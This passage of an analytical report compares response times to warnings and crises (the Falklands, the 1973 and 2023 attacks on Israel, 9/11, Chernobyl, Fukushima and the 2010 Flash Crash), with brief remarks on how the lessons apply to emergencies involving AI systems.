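In 1982 the British government acted within hours of its first clear warning that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands, but Argentina still captured them. Argentina had long claimed the islands, and the dispute grew worse in March, when Argentine workers landed without permission on South Georgia, a British island farther east. A committee under Lord Franks later traced what ministers knew each day, in a report that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published online.

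On March 30, a minute to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher reported no sign that Argentina was preparing to invade the Falklands. The next morning, intelligence analysts judged that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force. Early that evening, officials told the defence secretary, John Nott, that Argentina had set the early morning of April 2 for action. He went straight to Thatcher. By about 9 p.m. she had asked President Reagan to intervene, and the head of the navy had instructions to prepare a task force. At 7:30 p.m. on April 2, after the invasion, the cabinet agreed that the task force should sail.

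Officials estimated that a credible fleet would take about 24 days to assemble and reach the islands. To arrive by April 2, it would have needed its orders around March 9. Ministers sent a submarine on March 29 because of South Georgia, but it would have arrived on April 13, about 11 days too late. At a meeting on March 5, an official told the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, that an earlier government had secretly sent a small naval force in 1977. Carrington asked whether the Argentines had known about it and, on hearing that they had not, did not pursue the idea. A submarine ordered that day could have arrived by about March 20.

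Intelligence reports in early March 1982 suggested that Argentina would not invade the Falklands soon, so sending ships then would have been a precaution against something ministers considered unlikely. Britain received no clear warning early enough for ships to reach the islands before the invasion, so quicker meetings on March 31 would not have got them there in time.

### October 6, 1973, hour by hour

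Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. The times below come mainly from the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

- **3:50 a.m.:** Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary wakes her. Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, has met a well-placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, in London. Egypt and Syria will attack that evening.
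- **About 4:30 a.m.:** Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, tells the army to expect war at 6 p.m.
- **7:30 a.m.:** Meir arrives at her office.
- **8:05 a.m.:** She meets Zeira, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, David Elazar, and two other ministers.
- **About 9 a.m.:** The army begins to call up reservists.
- **10:15 a.m.:** Meir promises the American ambassador that Israel will not strike first.
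- **Noon:** The full cabinet meets.
- **2 p.m.:** Sirens interrupt the meeting as the attack begins.

The warning lag from Zamir's message was about five hours, more than four of which passed before the 8:05 meeting. At that meeting Elazar asked for 200,000 reservists, while Dayan suggested 50,000 to 60,000, according to Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Dayan feared that other countries would see a full call-up as proof that Israel had started the war. Elazar's war diary, quoted in Hidabroot's *Revealed*, shows that the government at first allowed only about 70,000. Meir then sided with Elazar, and Dayan ended the discussion by telling Elazar to call up the whole reserve.

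An earlier mobilisation order would have made only a limited difference. Bar-Joseph (2009) explains in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* that reservists made up about 80% of Israel's ground forces and that the army's plans assumed at least 48 hours' warning to mobilise them. The Jerusalem Post quotes a lower figure from the 8:05 meeting, at least 24 hours. The actual warning was ten hours. Even if the order had gone out at four in the morning, most reservists would still have been far from the front when the attack began at two in the afternoon. The first reservists were just reaching their bases at that time.

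The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, concluded that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week and an extensive one by the morning of Friday, October 5, at the latest. By Sunday evening, about 33 hours after the actual call-up began, Israel had enough reservists at the fronts to stop further advances. If mobilisation had gone at the same pace after an order at 9 a.m. on Friday, the same forces would have been in place at about 6 p.m. on Saturday. The army expected the attack at that hour, but it came four hours earlier. A Friday order would still have made a big difference, because the first units would have arrived much sooner than the rest.

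Disbelief caused the longer delay. Military intelligence held to what Israelis later called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war without aircraft that could strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Analysts therefore explained an unprecedented build-up as an Egyptian exercise and a defensive Syrian deployment. On October 5 they still rated the probability of war as low. Even at the 8:05 meeting, Zeira doubted that war would come. He argued that Sadat, the Egyptian president, knew he would lose and might back down.

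Routine also caused some delay. The Mossad had received an urgent message from its source a day before the final warning. According to Ynetnews, Zamir's aide, Freddy Eini, thought it meant war was imminent but did not want to wake Meir's secretary, and in the morning the secretary was in a meeting.

Another error occurred on the last morning. The telegram with Zamir's full report, translated by the archives in *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gave the time of the attack only as "towards evening", but by the time Zeira passed the warning on, the army was preparing for 6 p.m. The Agranat Commission found that this error further disrupted the deployment of the regular troops, especially along the Suez Canal. Bar-Joseph reports that only three of the 300 tanks there were in position when the firing started.

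Meir also turned down a pre-emptive air strike, which Elazar said would save many lives. She wanted American weapons and diplomatic support and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. This was a considered choice, unlike the days lost to disbelief. Nobody can know how Washington would have reacted to a strike. Marwan had suggested a less drastic step, publishing enough of the plan to convince the Egyptian command that Israel was ready. Meir instead privately asked the Americans to talk to the Egyptians and the Soviets.

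### The night before October 7, 2023

Fifty years later, Israel again had signs of an attack and a plausible reason to dismiss each one. Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, activated 45 Israeli SIM cards there, starting on the evening of October 5. According to Michigan Public (2025), agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted them because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. The Jewish Chronicle lists other signs from about 9 p.m. on October 6, including preparations for rocket fire and fighters entering tunnels.

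At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned other security bodies that the activity could point to a Hamas offensive. At 4:30 its chief briefed his deputies, and the service sent a team south to prepare for a possible infiltration. Sky News reports that senior army commanders also consulted during the night but chose to hold a full assessment early in the morning. Hamas attacked before that assessment took place.

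Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how military intelligence officers found an innocent explanation for every sign. Israel had also obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers considered it beyond the group's abilities. When the army released its findings in 2025, an official told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario", according to DW.

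In both wars, the date of the attack may have slowed the response. Marwan said Sadat chose October 6 because it was a Jewish holiday, and Israeli investigators believe Hamas chose October 7 for the same reason. The Nahal Oz base near Gaza had 162 soldiers that day, about half the usual weekday number, according to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. An institution's average response time therefore underestimates how long it will take to respond to an opponent who can choose when to attack.

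### September 11, 2001, minute by minute

Once an attack has begun, disbelief usually fades, and the speed of the response depends more on who can contact whom. The best record of this stage is the 9/11 Commission's account of how American air defence responded to the four hijacked airliners, which draws on radar data and recorded telephone calls. All times are a.m.

| Flight | Likely takeover | Controllers know or suspect | Military learns | Crash |
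|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:21 | 9:34, only that it is missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and none of the other three. For the first plane, 13 minutes passed between when the controller realised it had been hijacked and the call to the Northeast Air Defense Sector, the military command responsible for the area. Controllers in Boston telephoned the sector directly. Following procedure would have taken longer, because requests were supposed to go through the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to the Pentagon and the defence secretary's office.

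Two fighters received the order to take off at 8:46, just as the first plane hit the World Trade Center. They were airborne at 8:53, but nobody knew where to send them. They reached New York at 9:25, 22 minutes after the second crash. A second set of fighters took off from Virginia at 9:30 because of a false report that American 11 was still flying towards Washington. They followed a standard flight plan east over the ocean and were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

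The delay was longest for United 93, although by then everyone knew that the country was under attack. FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command centre answered that people higher up had to decide. At 9:49 the centre asked headquarters about requesting fighters and was told, "Oh, God, I don't know." Nobody at headquarters made the request. The plane crashed after its passengers attacked the hijackers, and the military learned of the hijacking four minutes after the crash.

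The order to shoot down hijacked planes shows how quickly such a decision can be made. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide asked Vice President Dick Cheney for permission to engage an approaching aircraft. Cheney, who said he had already discussed it with President Bush, agreed almost at once. The authorisation reached the air defence sector at 10:31, 16 to 21 minutes later. Commanders there were unsure what it meant for the pilots and did not pass it on. At 10:39 Cheney wrongly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had it. Other fighters that took off from a base near Washington at 10:42 did have permission to fire, but it came through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command.

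The commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The authorisation would have reached the sector between 8 and 18 minutes too late.

Some officials moved much faster by acting on their own authority. At 9:25, the command centre ordered a nationwide stop to take-offs while FAA executives were still discussing whether to do so. At about 9:42, its operations manager, Ben Sliney, told every aircraft in the country to land, an order nobody had given before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

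The military's first account of the morning of September 11, 2001 was badly wrong. In 2003, officials testified that they had learned of the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. That would have given them 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to respond to American 77. Tapes and logs showed that neither notification took place, and that United 93 had not even been hijacked by 9:16. This is a good reason to distrust any response time based only on an institution's own later account.

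### How long help took to reach the Israeli communities

Help took hours to reach some of the communities that Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, although Israel is a small country with a large army. The Israeli military's inquiries into individual battles give response times for several of these communities.

| Community | Attack | Help arrives | Forces regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mefalsim | About 30 attackers breach the entrance by 8 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. | 10:20 a.m. |
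| Re'im | First attempt recorded at 8:20 a.m., about 80 attackers inside by 9 a.m. | About 9:30 a.m. | – |
| Be'eri | Hamas in control from 9 a.m. | Larger forces after 1:30 p.m. | Overnight, between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. |

The times for Mefalsim come from Ynetnews' *IDF probe into Oct. 7 attack on Kibbutz Mefalsim*, and those for Re'im from i24NEWS. According to DW, small groups of soldiers arrived at Be'eri during the morning but took casualties and withdrew to the entrance. The IDF's *Battle of Kibbutz Be'eri* records about 700 soldiers and security personnel in the area by 6 p.m. An arrival time for Be'eri could therefore be hours earlier than the time when the troops there were strong enough to help the residents.

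The attack had disabled the organisation that should have directed the response. Hamas overran the army's Gaza Division from 6:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., according to TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe* (2025). The inquiry into another community, Ein Habesor, found that commanders had no overall picture of the fighting until that afternoon. Yaron Finkelman, the region's commanding general, admitted that air strikes to close the border could have begun an hour and a half earlier if he had raised the question with other commands, according to Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*.

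### What inquiries into failures leave out

Governments set up commissions after disasters and rarely investigate warnings that led to sensible precautions, so these inquiries can't show how often governments ignore warnings in general. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, notes that thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In her study of Pearl Harbor, which *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* describes as the seminal work on the subject, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the important signals stood out only afterwards. At the time, they were mixed in with a mass of irrelevant and contradictory reports. Franks similarly cautioned against hindsight in judging the Falklands case, and Thatcher promised to heed that caution when Parliament debated the report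 (Hansard, 1983).

When a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the warning can look like a false alarm. Britain sent troops to Kuwait in 1961, and the expected Iraqi attack never came. The troops may have deterred Iraq, or Iraq may never have intended to attack. In the spring of 1973, Israel prepared for war, although analysts under Zeira, the head of military intelligence, considered war unlikely. No war came, which made the analysts more persuasive when they judged war unlikely again that autumn.

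A systematic count of false alarms before wars is hard to find, but an invented example shows why one would be useful. Suppose an enemy attacks on one night in 2,000, and certain suspicious signs appear before 90% of attacks and on 1% of all other nights. Over 2,000 nights, the signs will appear on about 20 quiet nights and before an average of 0.9 attacks. When the signs appear, the chance that an attack will follow is therefore 0.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 4%. Officers who always dismiss the signs will be right about 96% of the time and will miss about one attack in 2,000 nights.

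That calculation reasonably supports the officers' forecast but does little to justify doing nothing. The signs would appear about four times a year. Waking extra crews and doubling the guard on four nights is a small burden compared with a 4% risk of a massacre, while calling up 200,000 reservists each time would be ruinous. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) also objects to sorting every warning into a simple success or failure. The Agranat Commission similarly thought Elazar should have recommended mobilisation on October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

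The hindsight objection is also weaker for the September 11 timings. Half an hour before United 93 crashed, controllers knew it had been hijacked, and even without hindsight that was too long to leave the military uninformed.

### Collecting, believing or acting

Disbelief accounts for most of the delay in four of the six attacks, those on the Soviet Union, Israel in 1973 and 2023, and Ukraine. Pearl Harbor is harder to classify because the Americans believed war was coming but had no clear intelligence that Hawaii was the target. The delay there came partly from collecting information and partly from failing to imagine the attack. Late information was the main problem only in the Falklands, where distance made it much worse.

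Slow action also contributed in most of these cases. Marshall sent his warning by telegram, Stalin issued his alert late, and Israeli reservists needed at least a day to mobilise. Slow action was the main problem only in the air defence of September 11, where controllers recognised most of the hijackings within minutes but the news did not reach people who could use it.

Six notorious failures cannot show how common each kind of delay is, but they suggest that better monitoring of AI systems would not be enough to use an opening between those systems. Officials would also have to believe an unfamiliar and probably ambiguous report while it was still useful. They would be more likely to act in time if they had agreed beforehand which minor, reversible steps to take on weak evidence, and who could order them without waiting for headquarters.

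## Accident investigations: Chernobyl and Fukushima

Governments can be slow to respond to a reactor accident even though, unlike in an attack, no enemy is trying to deceive them. The Soviet Union took a day and a half to evacuate the city beside the Chernobyl power plant in 1986. Japan ordered the first evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi plant within hours in 2011, but took six weeks to order the evacuation of badly contaminated areas farther away. Investigators have reconstructed both accidents in enough detail to explain most of the delays.

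### Chernobyl: a day and a half to move a city

The Chernobyl plant was in Soviet Ukraine, a few kilometres from Pripyat, a city of about 47,000 people. Most of the times for the first two days come from *The Chernobyl Cover-Up* by the historian Serhii Plokhy (2018), and the rest come from the general historical record.

- **April 26, 1:23 a.m.:** Reactor 4 explodes during a test.
- **About 5 a.m.:** The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, learns of an explosion and a fire, but hears that the reactor is intact. He approves a government commission.
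- **About 8 p.m.:** The commission's chairman, Boris Shcherbina, reaches Pripyat from Siberia.
- **Soon after 9 p.m.:** Three more explosions light up the reactor, and the wind carries radioactive material over parts of the city.
- **Around midnight:** Shcherbina agrees to an evacuation, and Premier Nikolai Ryzhkov approves it by telephone.
- **April 27, soon after 1 p.m.:** City radio tells residents that buses are coming.
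- **2 p.m.:** The evacuation begins. It is almost complete by 4:30.
- **April 28, morning:** Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detect contamination that did not come from their own reactors.
- **About 9 p.m.:** The Soviet Union announces the accident.
- **Early May:** The government extends the evacuation to 30 kilometres from the plant.

At Chernobyl, firefighters were at work within minutes, but the first evacuation buses left more than 36 hours after the explosion. If officials recognised the disaster when Shcherbina arrived, noticing took about 18½ hours, deciding about 4 and implementing the decision another 14. The last two figures are uncertain because, according to *Political Fallout* (Geist, 2014), many accounts wrongly date the final decision to the evening he arrived.

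The noticing time was long partly because the reports that reached the leadership were reassuring. The plant's director told Moscow that the reactor was undamaged, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). Makukhin, the first deputy minister of power, then sent the party's Central Committee a similar report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986). He wrote that staff were taking steps to cool the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the city. The report contained no radiation readings.

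The KGB did send readings to Moscow that day. *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP* (Bykhov, 1986) reported 4 to 14 microroentgens per second in Pripyat, or 14 to 50 milliroentgens per hour, roughly a thousand or more times normal background radiation. That fits the range Plokhy gives for the city that day, so at least one Soviet agency had a usable figure for Pripyat within hours. Geist quotes the KGB's figures as microroentgens per hour, which would be close to background, but the published text of Bykhov's report has "per second".

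The figures for the plant itself were much worse. Bykhov reported only 20 to 25 microroentgens per second there, and the working meters could not measure anything near the highest levels. The lack of instruments and the disbelief reinforced each other, because low readings supported the claim that the reactor was intact.

Once the commission accepted that the core was damaged, a 1963 rule gave officials a reason to wait. It required evacuation only if people's accumulated dose would reach 75 roentgens. At the calculated dose of about 4.5 roentgens a day, Pripyat's residents would have taken almost 17 days to reach that threshold. The commission's senior medical officer did not want to take responsibility for ordering people out sooner.

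Even Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government, sought permission. Two party secretaries refused, though one expressed sympathy, before Ryzhkov agreed. Local authorities had even less freedom to act. According to the National Security Archive's summary, a man named Gubarev wrote in a secret letter to the Central Committee that the radiation in the city was clear within an hour, but that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

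The authorities' fear of panic made the delay more harmful. They cut intercity telephone lines and forbade plant workers to tell their families what had happened. Children played outside and couples held weddings. Rumours spread before the government acted, and some residents had packed by the first morning. Serdyuk (1986), in *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation in the Region*, reported that the authorities had moved 27,500 people to two nearby districts and that about 20,000 had left separately.

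Geist found that Soviet civil defence officers urged the government to warn and move people promptly, while the party and the KGB worried more about their own legitimacy. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, heard "serious criticisms" of civil defence when it discussed the accident on April 29, according to the National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986).

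### What the Soviet government told the world

The Soviet government announced the accident about 68 hours after the explosion and about 12 hours after the Swedish detection. Swedish diplomats had asked for an explanation and learned nothing. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* says the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to submit an official request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The silence would probably have lasted longer without the Swedish detection. The National Security Archive translation shows that a Politburo group that first met on April 29 approved one text for the press, another for the leaders of some capitalist countries and a third for socialist ones.

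Radiation in Kyiv began to rise sharply on April 30, but the May Day parade went ahead the next day. The authorities later evacuated hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren from the city. Extending the evacuation zone around the plant from 10 to 30 kilometres displaced another 68,000 people, according to the archived encyclopaedia article *Chernobyl disaster*.

Officials had also been slow to act on a warning about the reactor's design. In an emergency, operators shut the reactor down by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. The rods had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered, which in some conditions briefly strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers found this effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that the chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made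 them. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The flaw had therefore gone uncorrected for more than two years when the reactor exploded, and the emergency shutdown may have been the decisive cause of the explosion.

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting that operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules. The Politburo had known since July that the reactor's design was also at fault, according to RNA News' *From the diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov*. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for others. They corrected their account six years later. Operators of similar reactors needed the right explanation much sooner, although Soviet engineers began modifying those reactors in the meantime.

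### Fukushima: a fast notice and a slow second stage

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi. In *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public*, Callen and Homma compiled a timeline from official reports, including those of the government's investigation committee and the Japanese parliament's independent commission (NAIIC). The times below for the emergency declaration and the hydrogen explosion come from the general historical record.

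- **March 11, 2:46 p.m.:** A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cuts the plant's outside power, and the running reactors shut down.
- **3:36 p.m.:** A tsunami floods the site.
- **3:42 p.m.:** TEPCO sends its first legal notice, reporting a loss of power.
- **4:45 p.m.:** A second notice reports that the emergency systems can no longer inject water into Units 1 and 2.
- **About 6:10 p.m.:** Water in Unit 1 falls below the top of the fuel, according to later calculations.
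- **7:03 p.m.:** Prime Minister Naoto Kan declares a nuclear emergency.
- **8:50 p.m.:** The local government orders an evacuation within 2 kilometres.
- **9:23 p.m.:** The national government extends it to 3 kilometres and tells people up to 10 kilometres away to stay indoors.
- **March 12, 5:44 a.m.:** The evacuation zone grows to 10 kilometres.
- **3:36 p.m.:** Hydrogen explodes in the Unit 1 building.
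- **6:25 p.m.:** The zone grows to 20 kilometres.
- **March 15, 11 a.m.:** The government advises people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors.
- **March 23:** It publishes a map from its radiation forecasts.
- **April 22:** It designates areas beyond 20 kilometres for relocation, mainly to the north-west.
- **May 15:** Residents begin to leave those areas.

TEPCO reported 69 minutes after the tsunami that it could not cool two reactors normally. The first evacuation order came four hours and five minutes after that report. Part of the delay was in declaring an emergency. Prime Minister Naoto Kan received the request for a declaration at about 5:40 p.m., but before approving it he asked about the legal basis and left for a meeting with other party leaders.

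Callen and Homma attribute the delay in warning the public to a notification system that needed several approvals and to the time officials spent choosing protective measures. Japan's plans relied on real-time forecasts of radiation doses. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, no rule directly triggered an evacuation based on a condition at the plant, such as a loss of cooling. The local and national governments also had overlapping powers, so they issued different orders 33 minutes apart.

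Staff inside the plant had poor information. At 10:10 p.m. they reported that water still covered the fuel in Unit 1, but the level had fallen below the top of the fuel four hours earlier, and the gauge was not designed for such conditions. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), whose ten-year review became available in English this year, found that some operators thought Unit 1's backup cooling system, the isolation condenser, was not working. The control room never conveyed this to the plant's emergency headquarters as its general view, although the two were close together and part of one organisation that badly wanted such news. Even the 27 people around the headquarters' table struggled to share information.

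Physical obstacles caused the next delay. By the early hours of March 12, pressure was building in Unit 1, and engineers wanted to vent steam and gas from its containment. Kan's office learned of this at 1:30 a.m., and he approved the venting. The industry minister formally ordered it at about 6:50 a.m., but workers did not succeed until about 2:30 p.m. because they had to open valves by hand in the dark, amid aftershocks and high radiation. While they worked, more hydrogen leaked into the building that later exploded.

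Unclear authority nearly caused another delay that evening. The industry ministry ordered TEPCO to cool Unit 1 with seawater at 5:55 p.m. A few minutes later, Kan heard about the plan and withheld approval because of an unresolved concern that seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. Nobody seems to have told him that the ministry had already issued the order. Workers began pumping at 7:04. At about 7:25, the prime minister's office told the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to wait, and TEPCO decided to suspend the injection, but Yoshida secretly continued it. Kan approved the injection at about 7:55, so if Yoshida had obeyed, cooling would have stopped for at least half an hour.

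### The areas north-west of the plant

Japan's longest delay came after teams had detected high radiation. On the evening of March 15, they measured 200 to 300 microsieverts per hour at some places more than 20 kilometres from the plant. Two days later they measured 170 microsieverts per hour at a point 30 kilometres to the north-west. At that rate, a person who stayed outdoors would receive 20 millisieverts in about five days. Actual doses built up more slowly because radiation levels fell and buildings gave some protection.

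The Japanese government did not adopt 20 millisieverts as its threshold for relocation until April 11, almost four weeks after the first high readings. It took another 11 days to designate the areas, then more than three weeks to start moving people. Officials had planned for an emergency within 10 kilometres of a plant and had to invent a policy for places beyond it.

The late release of the forecasts is harder to judge because the loss of power cut off the plant data that the forecasting system, SPEEDI, needed about what was escaping. Officials ran SPEEDI with assumed releases from March 11 and published a map 12 days later. By then, many people from the town of Namie had fled north-west into the path of the contamination, and they felt betrayed. TEPCO had been unable to reach Namie by telephone on the first day and sent staff there only on March 13.

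Callen and Homma argue that forecasts like SPEEDI's are too unreliable to guide the first evacuations, since nobody can predict when a containment will fail or which way the wind will be blowing when it does. Japan has since stopped using them for that purpose. This was a good reason not to wait for SPEEDI, but it does not excuse the slow use of actual measurements. American aircraft surveyed the area from March 17 to 19, and Japan had their data on March 20, more than a month before it designated the areas for relocation.

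### A closed and an open government compared

The table starts the Chernobyl clock at the explosion and the Fukushima clock at the tsunami.

| Stage | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| National officials hear of an accident | Under 4 hours | 6 minutes |
| Officials recognise that the core is damaged or soon will be | About 19 hours | 69 minutes |
| First evacuation order | About 22½ hours | 5¼ hours |
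| National public announcement | About 68 hours | About 4 hours |
| Evacuation reaches 20 km or more | About a week | 27 hours |
| Iodine for people nearby | Same day, in Pripyat's schools | Advice after 5 days |
| Action on contaminated areas outside the main zone | Over the following year | 42 days |

Japan was much faster at the stages that required someone to pass on bad news. Openness probably helped, but so did the law. Japan had strengthened the national government's role after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, and TEPCO was legally required to send its notices. The comparison is also skewed in Japan's favor, because the Chernobyl response times are measured from a point when radioactive material was already escaping, while officials at Fukushima had several hours between the loss of cooling and the first major release.

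The Soviet government did better than Japan's in some respects. Iodine tablets stop the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, but people need to take them before exposure or within an hour or two of it. Pripyat's schools gave them to children on the first day. Japan had stocks near the plant, but local officials waited for national advice, which came on March 16, after the evacuation. After deciding to evacuate Pripyat, the Soviet government had about 1,200 buses there by the next day and moved most of the city's residents in two and a half hours. Japan had to evacuate people from a region that an earthquake and a tsunami had just devastated, so its slower evacuation is weak evidence about its political system.

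Some information also reached the Japanese public late. A NAIIC survey found that only about a fifth of residents in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the 3-kilometre evacuation order came. TEPCO did not confirm until May that fuel had melted. Investigators appointed by TEPCO later found that the company's president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

Radiation readings north-west of Fukushima on March 15 were within the range of those in Pripyat on April 26, at a rough conversion of 10 millisieverts per roentgen. Soviet officials moved Pripyat's residents the next day, while residents of the Japanese areas waited two months to be moved. Radiation was rising in Pripyat and falling in Japan, which justifies some of the difference, but an open government can still be slow to respond when a danger falls outside its plans.

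Two disasters are too few to establish a distribution of response times, and these two differed in reactor type, decade and damage around the plant as well as in politics. Other accidents in open countries show how wide the range may be. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 56 hours passed before the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. At Tokaimura, the mayor took about four and a half hours to ask nearby residents to leave, and did not wait for the national government.

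### When protective action does the harm

The Fukushima evacuation killed patients whom rescuers moved unsafely from hospitals and nursing homes. Callen and Homma cite 51 such deaths by April 2011, which may have been preventable. Critically ill and bedridden patients from a hospital 5 kilometres from the plant spent about 10 hours travelling more than 200 kilometres, some without medical staff. Shelters would not admit patients before a contamination check, although contamination on their skin or clothes posed no significant danger.

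Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, including deaths from disrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. Not all resulted from the nuclear evacuation, because the earthquake and tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals. By comparison, a UN scientific committee found in 2013 that radiation had caused no observed health effects among the public.

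Evacuation reduced people's exposure, and on March 11 nobody could know how much radioactive material would escape, so that comparison does not prove that Japan should have left everyone at home. In the worst accidents, a release can injure or kill people within 2 to 5 kilometres in a matter of hours. Leaving at once was sensible for healthy people living that close, but bedridden patients might have been safer spending a few days in a staffed building than making a long bus journey.

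The sickest patients at that hospital suffered because their evacuation was both late and improvised. It began on the morning of March 14, more than two days after the government had ordered everyone within 10 kilometres to leave. A rescue team then abandoned its mission because of the radiation limit for female workers. Plans made before the accident could have provided suitable vehicles, medical staff and hospital beds.

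Some accounts also defend the delay at Pripyat, arguing that the wind was favourable at first and that people were safer indoors. Sheltering would have been a reasonable policy, but it requires telling people to stay inside. Apart from some advice to schoolchildren, the authorities gave no such instructions.

A faster evacuation would not have prevented many of Chernobyl's later illnesses. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account updated in April 2026, cites the UN committee's figure of about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal. Contaminated milk was a major cause, so many children far from the plant needed a prompt warning about food more than evacuation.

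Governments responding to a conflict between AI systems could face similar choices. Shutting down a data centre might stop a dangerous system within minutes, but could also cut off hospitals that depend on the same machines. An emergency plan would need to include a way to keep those hospitals running.

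## Market records: the 2010 Flash Crash and the regulators' response

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, before any regulator could decide what to do. Exchange records provide a far more exact timeline than those available for reactor accidents. Regulators then took 35 days to approve a new rule, 147 days to finish their explanation and almost three years to introduce a better rule.

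Much of the trading in such markets is algorithmic, meaning that computer programs decide when to place orders and at what price. Some programs split a large sale into small pieces so that it moves the price less. High-frequency traders use other programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second, earning a tiny profit each time and rarely holding anything for long. In 2010, most of these programs followed fairly simple rules, so the crash didn't require anything like modern AI.

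### Half an hour on May 6

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs' final joint report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. The times below are Eastern and come mainly from that report.

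- **2:32 p.m.:** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- **2:41:** High-frequency traders, who have been buying, start to sell as well. The price falls about 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** These traders buy and sell more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves. The price falls another 1.7%.
- **2:45:28:** The exchange's computers automatically pause E-mini trading for five seconds.
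- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to rise.
- **About 2:47:** The Dow Jones index of leading shares reaches its low, nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close.
- **2:51:** The selling program finishes.
- **About 3:00:** Most shares are back near their earlier prices.

The fund company had sold a similar number of contracts earlier in the year over more than five hours. This time its program had no limit on price or time and was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, which sets the program's target for the next minute at 4,500. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the target rises to 9,000, although no new buyers have appeared.

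By 2:45, orders to buy E-minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. In the last half-second before the pause, the sale of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by about 1.2%. Nearly half of that drop happened in five milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to notice a price change.

### What the five-second pause did

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built the pause into its software before the crash. A "stop" order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the software detects that a chain of these orders would move the price too far, it briefly stops trading so that people and programs can place new orders.

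CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its account, and the regulators' staffs also thought the pause had helped. Still, we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause.

The pause applied only to futures. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because the firms distrusted the prices or feared large losses. For some shares, the only remaining orders were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that nobody expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% above or below their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

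An older market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. It halted trading after a 10% fall in the Dow, whose worst loss that day was about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

No official action changed the course of the crash, so strictly speaking the crash has no official response time. The automatic pause came about thirteen and a half minutes after the selling program started, but within a moment of the chain of orders it was designed to stop.

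### How regulators spent 35 days

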